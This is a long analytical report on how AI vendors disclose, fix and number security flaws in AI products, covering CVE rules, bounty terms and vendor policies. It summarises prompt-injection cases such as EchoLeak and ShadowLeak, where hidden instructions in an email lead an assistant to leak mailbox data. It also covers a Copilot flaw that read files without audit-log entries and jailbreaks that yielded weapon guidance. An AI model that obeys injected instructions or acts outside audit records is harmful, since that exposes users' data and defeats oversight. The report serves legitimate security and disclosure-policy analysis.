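On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes read a file without leaving an entry in the customer's audit log, the record of who opened what. A dishonest employee could cause this deliberately, but it could also happen by chance, as it did for Korman. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

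Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* gives Korman's account of what followed. Microsoft marked his report as "reproducing" on 7 July, but by 10 July Copilot was already behaving differently. On 2 August Microsoft told him that it would release a full fix on 17 August and that he could publish on 18 August. It would not assign a CVE identifier, because Microsoft would update Copilot and customers had nothing to install. When Korman objected, Microsoft added that it had rated the flaw "important", one level below critical. On 14 August it told him that it had no plans to inform customers.

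Customers therefore had no notice from Microsoft that their logs from before 18 August might be incomplete. Even those who read Korman's post could not tell which entries were missing, because the logs held no trace of them. An organisation might have relied on such a log to investigate a departing employee, provide evidence in a lawsuit or show that it had protected medical records. Only Microsoft might have had other records it could use to work out which files were affected.

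The flaw did enter one public list, the OECD's incident monitor, as OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025). A later Copilot flaw that could expose emails received a CVE identifier, according to OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). The difference is consistent with Microsoft's promise to assign identifiers to critical cloud flaws, since the later flaw was rated critical. But Microsoft sets that rating itself, so its own judgment determines which flaws the promise covers.

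OpenAI's Deep Research is a ChatGPT agent that searches the web and can read a user's mailbox. The security company Radware found that a malicious email could make the agent send personal data from the mailbox to an attacker. According to the timeline in *ShadowLeak* (Radware, 2025), Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI's bug bounty on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware announced it on 18 September.

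The data left from OpenAI's servers, so customers' own security tools would have recorded nothing unusual. Radware saw no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, but it could not see OpenAI's records. Customers who read about the flaw in September could not find out whether the agent had sent anything from their mailboxes before the fix. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson welcoming such research, but the quoted statement does not mention any search for past victims.

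The repair also had limits. In January 2026 Radware demonstrated another attack on ChatGPT. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* reports that the attack got around OpenAI's existing protections. Radware and Pistachio sell security products and gain from alarming reports, but Microsoft's and OpenAI's replies support the main facts.

### The case for a quiet fix

Customers can sometimes act on news of a security fix even when they have no update to install. If Microsoft had announced its Copilot fix, customers could have looked for other evidence of who had read a file, or told an auditor that the log had gaps. Microsoft gave Korman the usual reason for not announcing a fix, that customers have nothing to do, but this is true only if the sole possible action is to install an update. Vendors can also announce fixes that require no customer action, as Google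 Cloud did in July 2026 for the missing permission check.

Another argument against announcing a fix is that it helps attackers, and AI has strengthened this argument for flaws that are still open. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the developer Anil Madhavapeddy, whose AI agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of what it was about, before a public patch existed. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports his conclusion that open-source projects need to patch and release faster.

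Once a fix is released, the same development favours announcing it, because attackers can have an agent study every public code change, while most users will never read one. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) warns that silent fixes give attackers this opportunity. In 21 of the cases it examined, an average of 962 days passed between the patch and public disclosure. The researchers chose cases with long delays, so the average is not typical, but it shows how long the opportunity can last. With a hosted service, the main risk of an announcement is that details of a partial fix will help attackers get round it.

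Vendors can also say that they make too many small changes to announce them all. *Favia* counts 9,981 CVEs on the mailing list for the Linux kernel by the end of 2025, and few customers could read that many notices. That volume is a good reason to group minor fixes in a monthly list, but it hardly justifies leaving a flaw unannounced when the vendor rates it as critical or important.

The case for not announcing a fix is strongest when the flaw was in a hosted service, the fix is complete and nobody exploited the flaw. But customers can't verify that nobody exploited it, and the vendor can only be confident of this if its logs cover the whole period of exposure. At a minimum, the vendor could publish the dates of exposure and say how far back it searched its logs. Silence is much harder to defend when old versions are still in use or when customers need to review past events.

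### "Working as intended"

A vendor can also avoid an announcement by denying that there was a flaw, and sometimes it is right. In 2026 the security company OX objected that a connection method in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting AI models to tools, could run an attacker's commands. Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and left it to developers to check what they pass to the protocol. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* gives the best technical argument for Anthropic's position, which is that filtering inside the protocol would either break the connection or move the problem elsewhere. OX replies that 200,000 developers won't all do the checking correctly, and a reasonable person could side with either company.

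A limit is probably real if the vendor had documented it before the report arrived, with advice on how to work safely within it. A warning added only afterwards, as with Anthropic's code reviewer, may still describe a real limit, but it is new to existing users, who should hear about it.

A product's features and documentation are also evidence of what the vendor intended. GitHub had built filters to stop Copilot Agent from leaking credentials, so it's hard to accept that leaking them was within the intended design. The Claude Code sandbox is a clearer case, because its documentation said the setting would block all traffic.

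A final check is whether the vendor could reduce the harm without making the product useless. An agent that reviews code has to read what strangers write, so it will remain open to prompt injection. But Guan argues that it doesn't need every tool or credential within its reach, and the vendor can remove the rest. Unnecessary access is therefore a choice the vendor can correct and announce, even though the model's susceptibility is a design limit. The vendor should still warn customers about that limit if they would otherwise rely on protection they don't have.

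### Judging a vendor's record

1. Collect the flaws that outsiders have reported in the vendor's products over the past two years, from researchers' posts, conference talks, bounty credits and public incident lists.
2. For each flaw, look for an advisory and a CVE identifier. Search for the names of components as well as the product, and read the release notes and documentation changes from around the date of the fix.
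3. Write down when the vendor received the report, fixed the flaw and told users. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a disclosure window of 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others, which is a demanding but useful yardstick for any vendor's own products.
4. Don't count silence against the vendor if the flaw was in a hosted service, the fix was complete and the vendor has said that its logs cover the whole period and show no abuse.
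5. For the remaining flaws, check whether users could learn which versions and dates were affected, and what to review or replace.
6. Test what you can in your own account. Datadog Security Labs compared the events that Microsoft says it logs for Copilot Studio with the events that actually appeared, and found gaps. A customer can do the same by performing a few actions and looking for them in the log.
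7. Compare vendors by how they handled the flaws you found, and not by the number of flaws. A vendor with a short list may have safer products, or it may have attracted fewer researchers.

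## Deciding whether a flaw in an AI service gets a CVE identifier

Anyone can request a CVE identifier, including the researcher who found the flaw. For most commercial AI products, the request goes first to the vendor, which is often the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products. The vendor decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, whether to assign it an identifier. The finder can challenge either decision.

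### Who decides first, and who can overrule them

The CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) whose scope best fits the product gets the first opportunity to assign an identifier, which the CVE Program calls a "right of first refusal". Organisations called Roots supervise groups of CNAs, and MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the programme, acts as a CNA of last resort. Under the rules in force since 25 August 2026, a finder's options after a refusal depend mainly on whether the flaw is already public.

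| Situation | What happens next |
|---|---|
| The flaw is public, and the vendor declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours | A Root must decide whether there is a vulnerability. If there is, it has 72 hours to have another CNA number it |
| The flaw is not public, and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability | The finder must open a dispute |
| The flaw is not public, and the vendor accepts that it is a vulnerability but won't number it | The finder can ask a CNA of last resort, or assign a number directly if the finder is a CNA with suitable scope |
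| The vendor takes requests only under terms that restrict publication | The vendor loses its first right, and the finder can go to another CNA |

Publication therefore strengthens the finder's position a good deal, because a Root must then look at the evidence if the vendor answers "no vulnerability". Before publication, the vendor can give that answer and leave the finder to argue.

The rule on restrictive terms is new in the August 2026 version and could affect AI vendors. Anthropic's bounty terms of May 2026, for example, ask researchers not to reveal even that a flaw exists until the company gives written permission. A vendor can keep such terms for its bounty but must offer another way to request an identifier.

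In a dispute, the finder first argues with the CNA and can then appeal to its Root and eventually to a Council of Roots. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, if the finder is right about a record and the CNA still won't change it, a CNA of last resort marks the record as disputed. According to MITRE, disputes over published records are more common than disputes over whether a vulnerability exists. This may be because CNAs rarely refuse to recognize a vulnerability, or because finders give up after a refusal.

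Appeals can succeed. In one case described in CVE Board minutes, a vendor disagreed about a flaw with a second CNA, which was acting for a researcher. MITRE put the two in contact, and the second CNA eventually published the record. A researcher without a CNA's support would probably have found it harder to appeal successfully.

### What counts as a vulnerability

The rules define a vulnerability as a weakness "that can be exploited, causing a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". The definition also covers conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The word "implicit" is important for AI products because a vendor may never have promised in writing that its assistant won't send a customer's files to strangers, but any customer would assume it.

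CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) "MUST NOT consider the type of technology", such as cloud services or artificial intelligence, as "the sole basis for determining assignment". So a vendor that acts as a CNA can't refuse an identifier solely because the product is hosted or contains a language model. If a flaw exists only in hosted services, the record carries the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", which lets customers filter out flaws they can't patch.

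The rules recommend assigning a CVE identifier to any vulnerability that is public or soon will be. They also recommend that a CNA both publish a vulnerability and assign it an identifier if the potential harm is significant or if the flaw "requires action or risk assessment" by anyone besides the CNA and the supplier. If a CNA can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should "err on the side of assignment".

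Microsoft's refusal to assign a CVE identifier to the Copilot audit-log flaw in August 2025 is hard to reconcile with these recommendations. Customers had to assess whether they could still rely on their logs, and Korman was about to publish. In its 2024 announcement, Microsoft had stressed that either significant harm or the need for outside action is enough to meet the recommendation, and had encouraged other CNAs to consider this point. But the rules use the word "SHOULD", which the CVE Program defines as a recommendation, so Microsoft did not break a binding rule.

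A vendor that keeps a flaw secret faces even less pressure. CNAs must not assign identifiers to flaws they don't intend to publish, unless someone else has published them or is likely to. So if a vendor patches a flaw silently and nobody else has published it or is likely to, the rules forbid giving it a CVE identifier. The rules recommend publishing serious flaws, but the numbering system can't force a vendor to do so.

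Prompt injection is harder to classify. Ways around an imperfect defence normally don't qualify for a CVE identifier, but the rule makes exceptions when the defence is "fundamentally ineffective" or the vendor made a specific mistake in building it. If a filter catches most malicious emails but misses one with unusual wording, the miss would probably not get an identifier. A flaw that turned the filter off altogether when an email contained a certain character should get one.

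The rules also apply to the dispute between Anthropic and OX over the Model Context Protocol. Each product that uses a specification insecurely gets its own identifier, unless there is no secure way to use the specification, in which case the specification gets a single one. Anthropic's view that developers should check what they pass to the protocol implies that secure use is possible, so the identifiers would go to other companies' products. When a CNA is unsure, the rules recommend giving each product its own identifier, which favours the specification's author.

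### How four vendors apply the rules

| Vendor | Flaws in hosted services | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Generally no identifier | Covers only flaws that outsiders report; excludes model safety |
| Anthropic | Within its scope as a CNA | Reserves "sole discretion" over whether a reported vulnerability exists |
| Microsoft | Identifiers for critical flaws, even if customers need not act | Microsoft sets the severity rating |
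| Google Cloud | The same promise for critical flaws | Google sets the severity rating |

OpenAI's policy on CVE identifiers, published on 20 November 2025, covers only exploitable and important flaws "discovered outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes" (OpenAI, 2025). If an OpenAI employee finds a serious flaw in a released product, the policy doesn't provide for an identifier, although customers were exposed to the same risk as if an outsider had found it. The CVE rules don't distinguish between flaws found by the vendor and flaws found by outsiders.

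Vendors have a reasonable case for not assigning CVE identifiers to some internal findings. Customers gain nothing from a record of a flaw that engineers removed before release, and if vendors had to publish every such flaw, they might put less effort into looking for them. This argument does not apply to flaws that were live for months, such as the Claude Code sandbox flaw that Anthropic's own staff found before Guan reported it.

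The CVE rules' exclusion of systems that no customer uses matters more as vendors use AI to search their own code. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported the company's own count in November. Radical Notion's *Anthropic Vulnerabilities* listed only 39 CVEs in Anthropic's products by August. The two numbers measure different things, and many of the 18,000 issues were presumably in excluded systems. Still, a vendor now does far more security work than its CVE record can show.

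OpenAI also says that it will "generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues", meaning flaws on its own machines. A flaw like ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, would therefore not normally get one. Even with the exceptions that "generally" allows, a policy based on where the software runs is hard to reconcile with the ban on refusing IDs solely because of the type of technology.

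OpenAI sends jailbreaks, hallucinations and "policy bypasses" to separate channels for model safety. But prompt injection may expose a customer's data through the model's behaviour, so a report of it could count as either a safety or a security issue. If the vendor treats it as a safety issue, the CVE policy doesn't cover it.

Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026. *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that its scope covers software, services and open-source projects that Anthropic develops, maintains or distributes. Anthropic may therefore assign CVE identifiers to flaws in its hosted products, but the scope doesn't show whether it will. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) predates the appointment by more than a year and doesn't mention CVE identifiers. Anthropic can use the "sole discretion" it reserves in that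 policy to decide how it treats a report, but the finder still has the right to dispute the decision within the CVE system.

Microsoft assigns CVE identifiers to flaws in its hosted services. Security Point Break (2026) describes eight cloud flaws that received identifiers in May 2026 although customers had nothing to install. Microsoft's list of security updates has a column showing whether customers need to act, so those who care only about patches can skip the other entries. This largely answers the objection that assigning identifiers to hosted flaws would overwhelm customers with notices.

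### EchoLeak and the coding agents

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that worked much like the one in the invented mail assistant. The hidden instructions took effect when the recipient later asked Copilot a related question, without their having to click on anything.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, rated it critical and assigned it CVE-2025-32711. Two months later, it refused to assign a CVE identifier to the audit-log flaw in the same product because it had rated that flaw one step lower. Customers therefore had no CVE record to find for the second flaw.

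In the coding-agent findings of August 2026, vendors disagreed about whether there was a flaw at all. The flaws in Claude Code and Gemini CLI received CVE identifiers, but the one in OpenAI's Codex did not because OpenAI regarded the behaviour as intended. A security team that searched the CVE database would have found a reason to review its use of Claude Code or Gemini CLI, but not of Codex.

OpenAI could be right, since a coding agent has to run code and a risk the user knowingly accepts is not a vulnerability. But like the other two vendors, OpenAI released a mitigation, which suggests it saw something worth changing. Under the CVE rules, the decision should depend on what the documentation promised and what an ordinary user would expect. Because the findings were public, anyone who disagreed with OpenAI could ask a Root to decide.

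A product's flaws can get CVE identifiers even if its vendor isn't a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). *anthropics — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories*, a public list, dates CVE-2026-54316, the identifier for a Claude Code flaw, to 23 June. Anthropic became a CNA five weeks later, so another CNA must have issued the identifier.

Before Anthropic was appointed a CNA, an outside CNA could also assign a CVE identifier to a flaw that Anthropic did not accept. Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* (2026) describes three flaws that could let an attacker run commands through Claude Code. Anthropic closed two of the reports as "Informative", comparing the behaviour to a feature of the programming tool Git. Phoenix Security replied that the Git feature had led to seven CVEs since 2020.

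NVD's *CVE-2026-35020* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, shows that the security company VulnCheck supplied the identifier for one of the two on 6 April. Tenable's *CVE-2026-35020* (2026) records that the CNA later rejected it because an attacker would first need to control the program's environment variables (settings it reads when it starts), and anyone with that much access could already run code. The record of the third flaw, the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-35021*, is tagged "disputed".

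The withdrawal seems reasonable, and anyone can read the original claim and the reason for rejecting it. If the same report arrived today, Anthropic would have the first right to decide whether it gets a CVE identifier, and a refusal might leave no public record unless the finder published or appealed.

### The conflict of interest

A vendor that is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products controls part of the evidence customers use to judge it. Each identifier it assigns can trigger customers' scanners, prompt questions from their security teams and be quoted by competitors. Not assigning one does the vendor very little harm, especially when the person who found the flaw doesn't want a dispute. The CVE Board can remove a CNA for serious or repeated breaches of the rules, but many of the relevant rules are recommendations.

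The usual defence of letting vendors decide is that only they know the product well enough to judge. Outsiders often can't see the source code, the intended design or another safeguard that would stop the attack. They also make mistakes. Anthropic was the outsider when it searched for flaws in other people's software. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe vulnerabilities.

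Taking the decision away from vendors would not make it neutral, because the people who find flaws also have an interest in it. When curl's maintainer, who posts as bagder, wrote that a reporter had gone to MITRE after being refused a CVE, another developer replied that "everyone wants a CVE on their CV". Security companies also gain publicity from identifiers.

The vendor's knowledge is a good reason to let it decide first, but a weaker reason to make its decision final, because the decision involves more than whether an attack works. A vendor may know exactly how its logging code failed but not know which customers relied on those logs in court. The rules partly account for this by recommending that other CNAs agree when a supplier says its product has a vulnerability. They make no such recommendation when a supplier says it doesn't.

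AI companies are also starting to find flaws on a large scale. In April 2026, Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that funds the CVE Program, called for them to play a bigger part in it (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, 2026). The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which such companies can assign CVE identifiers to flaws that their models find in other suppliers' products.

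The trial has safeguards against a flood of poor records. A person must validate each finding, and the AI company must supply evidence that others can reproduce. The company can't assign an identifier to a flaw if the supplier is itself a CNA. If the supplier isn't a CNA, the company must notify it and can publish the record after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so.

The pilot also asks participants to assign an identifier to every qualifying flaw that becomes public, "regardless of severity level". AI vendors' policies for their own products are less strict. OpenAI assigns identifiers only to important flaws in its products, and Microsoft and Google promise them for flaws in hosted services only when the flaws are critical. If vendors had to meet the pilot's standard for their own products, they could no longer use a severity rating to avoid assigning an identifier, but the standard would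 still not cover flaws that nobody publishes.

### What a count of AI vulnerabilities can show

Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, counted 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025, 34.6% more than in 2024. They searched 330,239 records by keyword, then used a language model to check which ones concerned AI. Of the 6,086 they found from 2018 onwards, 3,127 involved AI hardware, such as graphics chips, or the software that runs it. Only 363 involved AI agents. The total therefore consists mostly of flaws in drivers and software libraries, and gives little information about assistants such as ChatGPT or Copilot.

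CVE counts also rise when people look harder for flaws. Girnus and colleagues found 194 AI-related CVEs in 2020 and 539 in 2021, and attribute the jump to Google's audit of TensorFlow, its machine-learning library. The audit made the library safer, but the additional CVEs made the record look worse. Severe CVEs across all software similarly rose in 2026, after Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit flaws by itself. Epoch AI (2026) found more than 3.5 times as many in June as in any month before the announcement.

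Comparisons between vendors are even less reliable. Suppose two vendors each confirm 50 flaws in a year. One assigns CVEs to all of them, while the other assigns CVEs only to the five in software that customers install. The second vendor would appear ten times safer because of its policy. A vendor with many CVEs may be careless, but it may also have more products, have more researchers examining them or be more willing to publish.

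Readers can also easily confuse flaws in a company's products with flaws the company found elsewhere. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 CVEs, while Radical Notion counts 39 in Anthropic's own products. Counts for Anthropic's products also vary. *anthropics — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories* gives 38 in its heading and 28 in the description below it.

Many findings are never counted. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 possible flaws to open-source projects, which had patched 629 of them (Anthropic, 2026). The reports had led to 733 advisories, counting both CVEs and GitHub's own identifiers. Some of the remaining reports will be false alarms, and others are real flaws that have not yet been fixed.

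CVE data are still useful for narrower purposes. A record is good evidence that someone reported a particular flaw, and a set of records can show which kinds of mistake recur. Changes in one vendor's count can be informative if its policy, its products and the effort spent searching for flaws have stayed roughly the same. For hosted AI services, the total number of CVE records is at best a lower bound on the number of flaws.

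### Fewer records with an independent assessment

Customers can't judge how urgent a flaw is from its CVE identifier alone. For years NIST, the US standards agency, has added details to CVE records in its National Vulnerability Database, including severity scores and product names in a form that scanners can read. This is called enrichment.

In April 2026 NIST sharply reduced the number of CVE entries it enriches. According to flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry* (2026), a critical blog post, NIST now enriches only flaws that attackers are known to have used and flaws in software that the federal government uses or that a 2021 executive order classes as critical. It gives all other flaws the lowest priority, with no date for enriching them. NIST made the change because of the volume of CVE submissions, which grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according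 to the post.

The CVE rules require a record to name an affected product but not to give a severity score. Many AI records lacked a score even before the cut. In the data that Girnus and colleagues extracted in January 2026, 2,829 of the 6,086 AI-related CVEs had no score. Of those with a score, 48.9% were high or critical. The share for the whole set could be anywhere from 26.2%, if none of the unscored flaws were high or critical, to 72.7%, if all of them were. That range is too wide to tell whether AI flaws are unusually serious, and it will probably widen as more records go without a score.

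The cut also gives vendors more influence over the scores that remain. If NIST doesn't assess a flaw, the vendor's own rating may be the only one customers see. Microsoft's rating would then determine both whether a hosted flaw gets a CVE identifier and how serious it looks in the published record.

NIST's priority for exploited flaws helps less with hosted AI than with installed software. NIST can prioritise an exploited flaw only if somebody has noticed and reported the attack, and the evidence of an attack on a hosted service is usually in the vendor's logs. A vendor can therefore keep a flaw from being prioritised by not looking for abuse or not reporting it. Anyone analysing records from after April 2026 should separate vendors' scores from independent ones and treat a missing score as unknown rather than low.

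## Setting the terms on which outsiders report flaws

An outsider who finds a flaw in an AI product usually has to report it on terms the vendor wrote. These cover which flaws the vendor wants to hear about, what it may pay and when the finder can publish. They can keep a flaw out of the public record before anyone considers issuing an advisory or assigning a CVE identifier.

### What 264 vendors ask for

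Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors take reports of flaws from outsiders. They chose the vendors from the AI product lists of Gartner, a market research company, then checked bounty platforms, search engines and each vendor's website for a reporting policy. They found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the vendors (36%). About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest gave little more than an email address.

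The researchers sorted the 168 policies they found into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour, which is a promise not to take action against people who follow stated rules when finding or reporting a flaw. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided the relevant text of those vendors' policies into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. Two researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages and agreed closely, scoring 0.816 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

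They then grouped all 264 vendors by their position on AI flaws:

- 46 clarify it. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encourage AI reports and explain what they want. Another 29 mostly just list products or types of flaw, and eight, including OpenAI, send AI issues to a separate channel without a reward. OpenAI has since begun to pay for some of them.
- 115 are silent, so a finder has to guess whether a general security policy covers AI.
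- 103 are restrictive. This label is a little misleading, because 96 of them are the vendors with no reporting channel. Only seven explicitly refuse AI reports.

The policies that mention AI contain 140 statements about whether a type of flaw is in scope. These are the counts for some of the main types:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
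| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Poisoning of training data | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors usually accept flaws described by what an attacker gains, such as a customer's data, but are much less willing to accept flaws described by how the model behaved. A finder may therefore do better to report "any sender can read a customer's files" than "the model follows hidden instructions", even when both describe the same attack. The numbers are small, though, since prompt injection is in scope in 71% of the statements about it, but that is only ten statements in a sample of 264 vendors.

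Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents involving these vendors in the AI Incident Database. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accept reports of such problems. The database relies on press reports and public submissions, so if vendors underreport security incidents, other kinds of failure will look more common by comparison.

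Comparing vendors' policies with academic work suggests that the policies lag behind research. In 2016, academics published an attack that copies a model through its answers, and Google and Microsoft became the first vendors to put such attacks in scope in 2023. The lag was much shorter for prompt injection, which the software company Asana agreed to consider in 2020. The comparison is best read as rough, because the paper's article counts differ between its abstract (260 academic articles) and its method section (146 articles on types of attack and 359 conference papers).

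A study of policy texts can't show how vendors behave. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, doesn't mention AI flaws in its policy, but it has patched a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code. A vendor with a generous policy could ignore the reports it receives. Ten vendors also run private bounties whose scope only invited researchers can see. Estimating underreporting would require knowing how many reports each vendor received and rejected, and how often a finder wanted to publish but could not.

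### Who decides when a finder can publish

The terms of the four largest vendors differ most on publication. The table draws on OpenAI's November 2025 policy and press reports on its 2023 bounty launch, Anthropic's May 2026 bounty terms, Google's general bounty rules as of February 2025, and Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* as updated on 20 November 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft |
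|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the finder can publish | After a fix or "sufficient mitigation", on a coordinated timeline | After written confirmation | After "reasonable advance notice" | In outline after the fix, with attack details 30 days later |
| Deadline for the vendor | None | None | A "sensible timeframe" | None |
| Safe harbour | Offered in 2023, but not after threats | Yes, if Anthropic judges that the finder acted in good faith | None in the general rules | Yes, if Microsoft judges that any breach was accidental or in good faith |
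| Payment | From $200 in 2023 | At Anthropic's discretion | Up to $20,000 for AI flaws | $100 to $30,000 for Copilot |
| Jailbreaks | Private campaigns only | Outside the main bounty | Outside the AI bounty | No bounty for content issues |

Anthropic's terms give it the most control. The company says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But it tells them not to reveal a flaw "until you have received written confirmation from us", and sets no deadline for its reply. In practice this gives Anthropic a veto, even if it never intends to use it. Researchers may still report similar flaws to other companies.

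Microsoft lets finders publish without its consent once it has released a fix. The weakness is that Microsoft decides when to release the fix. Under its terms, finders who "impose a fix timeline" at any point in the case "will forfeit" their eligibility for a bounty. A finder who publishes too early may also have to return the bounty. If Microsoft breaks the terms, the finder can recover at most $100 in damages.

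OpenAI asks finders not to "share or publicize the vulnerability details" while it works on a fix. When it launched its bounty, it required finders to wait for authorisation before disclosing a flaw, and aimed to give it within 90 days of a report, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). The 2025 policy gives no target time, but it lets the wait end once the flaw is sufficiently mitigated. This is useful for flaws such as prompt injection that have no complete fix. Under Microsoft's wording, a finder could wait indefinitely for a fix to such a flaw.

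Google gives people who find flaws the most freedom. It asks for notice before they publish and promises to fix flaws within a reasonable time. Someone who publishes too soon will usually lose the reward, though Google considers each case individually.

Anthropic applies disclosure windows of 30 and 45 days to flaws it finds in other organisations' software, but gives people who report flaws to it no comparable date. OpenAI is more consistent, since its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no default deadline for other companies either.

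### How the terms change the record

If the vendor of the invented mail assistant excludes prompt injection from its reporting terms, the researcher who found the flaw may not bother to report it, and the vendor then has nothing to count or fix. Some people post excluded flaws on social media instead. This creates a public record, but others may see the attack before the vendor does.

If the flaw is in scope and the vendor pays only for silence, only the vendor and the finder can read the report. Under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, a complete report of an information leak that Microsoft rates "important" earns $6,000. A researcher who announces at the start that they will publish after 90 days gives up that sum. A security company that wants publicity can easily afford this, but an independent researcher may need the money, so published findings may come disproportionately from companies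 with something to sell.

Finders can avoid the conditions, but they lose the reward. Microsoft lets them opt out of its bounty, and the CVE rules give those who want an identifier a way around restrictive terms.

Payment rules can also affect how a vendor fixes a flaw. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads only to a warning in the documentation, the amount Guan received for his attack on its code reviewer. Microsoft pays nothing for a flaw that it resolves in this way. A vendor that chooses to change the manual instead of the product therefore saves money on both the fix and the payment to the researcher. The saving is trivial for a company of this size, but the low payment also discourages researchers from spending time on such flaws.

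The lack of a safe harbour discourages people from looking for flaws in the first place. Testing an AI product often means breaking its usage rules, for example by trying to make it produce forbidden output. HackerOne, which runs bounties for other companies, describes a safe harbour as a binding commitment and notes that the US Justice Department recommends one. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67% of policies that mention AI, but in only 18% of the others.

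Microsoft's clause is the most specific of the four. It treats research within its rules as authorised under the main US anti-hacking law and waives certain copyright claims. But Microsoft can't bind other companies, which is a serious gap for AI agents because they often work through those companies' mailboxes, websites and tools. A researcher who tests how Copilot handles another company's service could still face legal action from that company.

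### Separate terms for jailbreaks

Vendors mostly exclude jailbreaks from their security bounties and handle them through other channels, sometimes on much stricter terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) compare these arrangements in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Both have a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to vendors and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.

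OpenAI and Anthropic offer bounties for jailbreaks that get their models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic forbids them to reveal jailbreaks "(even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent", and OpenAI's NDA covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". These terms are stricter than either company's ordinary security terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the other companies.

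Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, launched for its Fable 5 model, is far more open. Submissions are unpaid, but anyone can submit without an NDA, tell other affected vendors and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the US government reportedly forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 over its cyber abilities. The subject matter could also explain part of it. Instructions for a chemical weapon stay dangerous after the vendor blocks the prompt that produced them, whereas a description of a blocked cyber jailbreak may be fairly harmless.

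That difference justifies keeping the instructions, and perhaps the full prompt, secret permanently, but not hiding that someone broke a named model's safeguards in a given month. Secrecy is easier to defend when a programme tests safeguards before release, as Anthropic has done, because no one depends on them yet.

OpenAI (2026) opened a separate safety bounty in March for problems such as agents that leak a user's data. The bounty doesn't cover jailbreaks, and a prompt injection attack qualifies only if it works at least half the time. This threshold makes reports easier to check but excludes attacks that could do real damage. If an attack works one time in ten and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 20 emails has an 88% chance of at least one success.

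People outside these programmes may have no useful way to report a flaw. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Google offers a "thumbs-down" button and a legal complaint form, but neither lets the finder describe a method and track the report.

### The vendors' reasons

Vendors have to filter out poor reports. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and closes AI-written reports that are theoretical or false. Microsoft can suspend people who send large numbers of reports that no human has checked. Curl's maintainers had a similar problem with reports from Anthropic's own scanner. But a vendor can require a demonstration without restricting what the finder later publishes, so the number of poor reports does not justify confidentiality.

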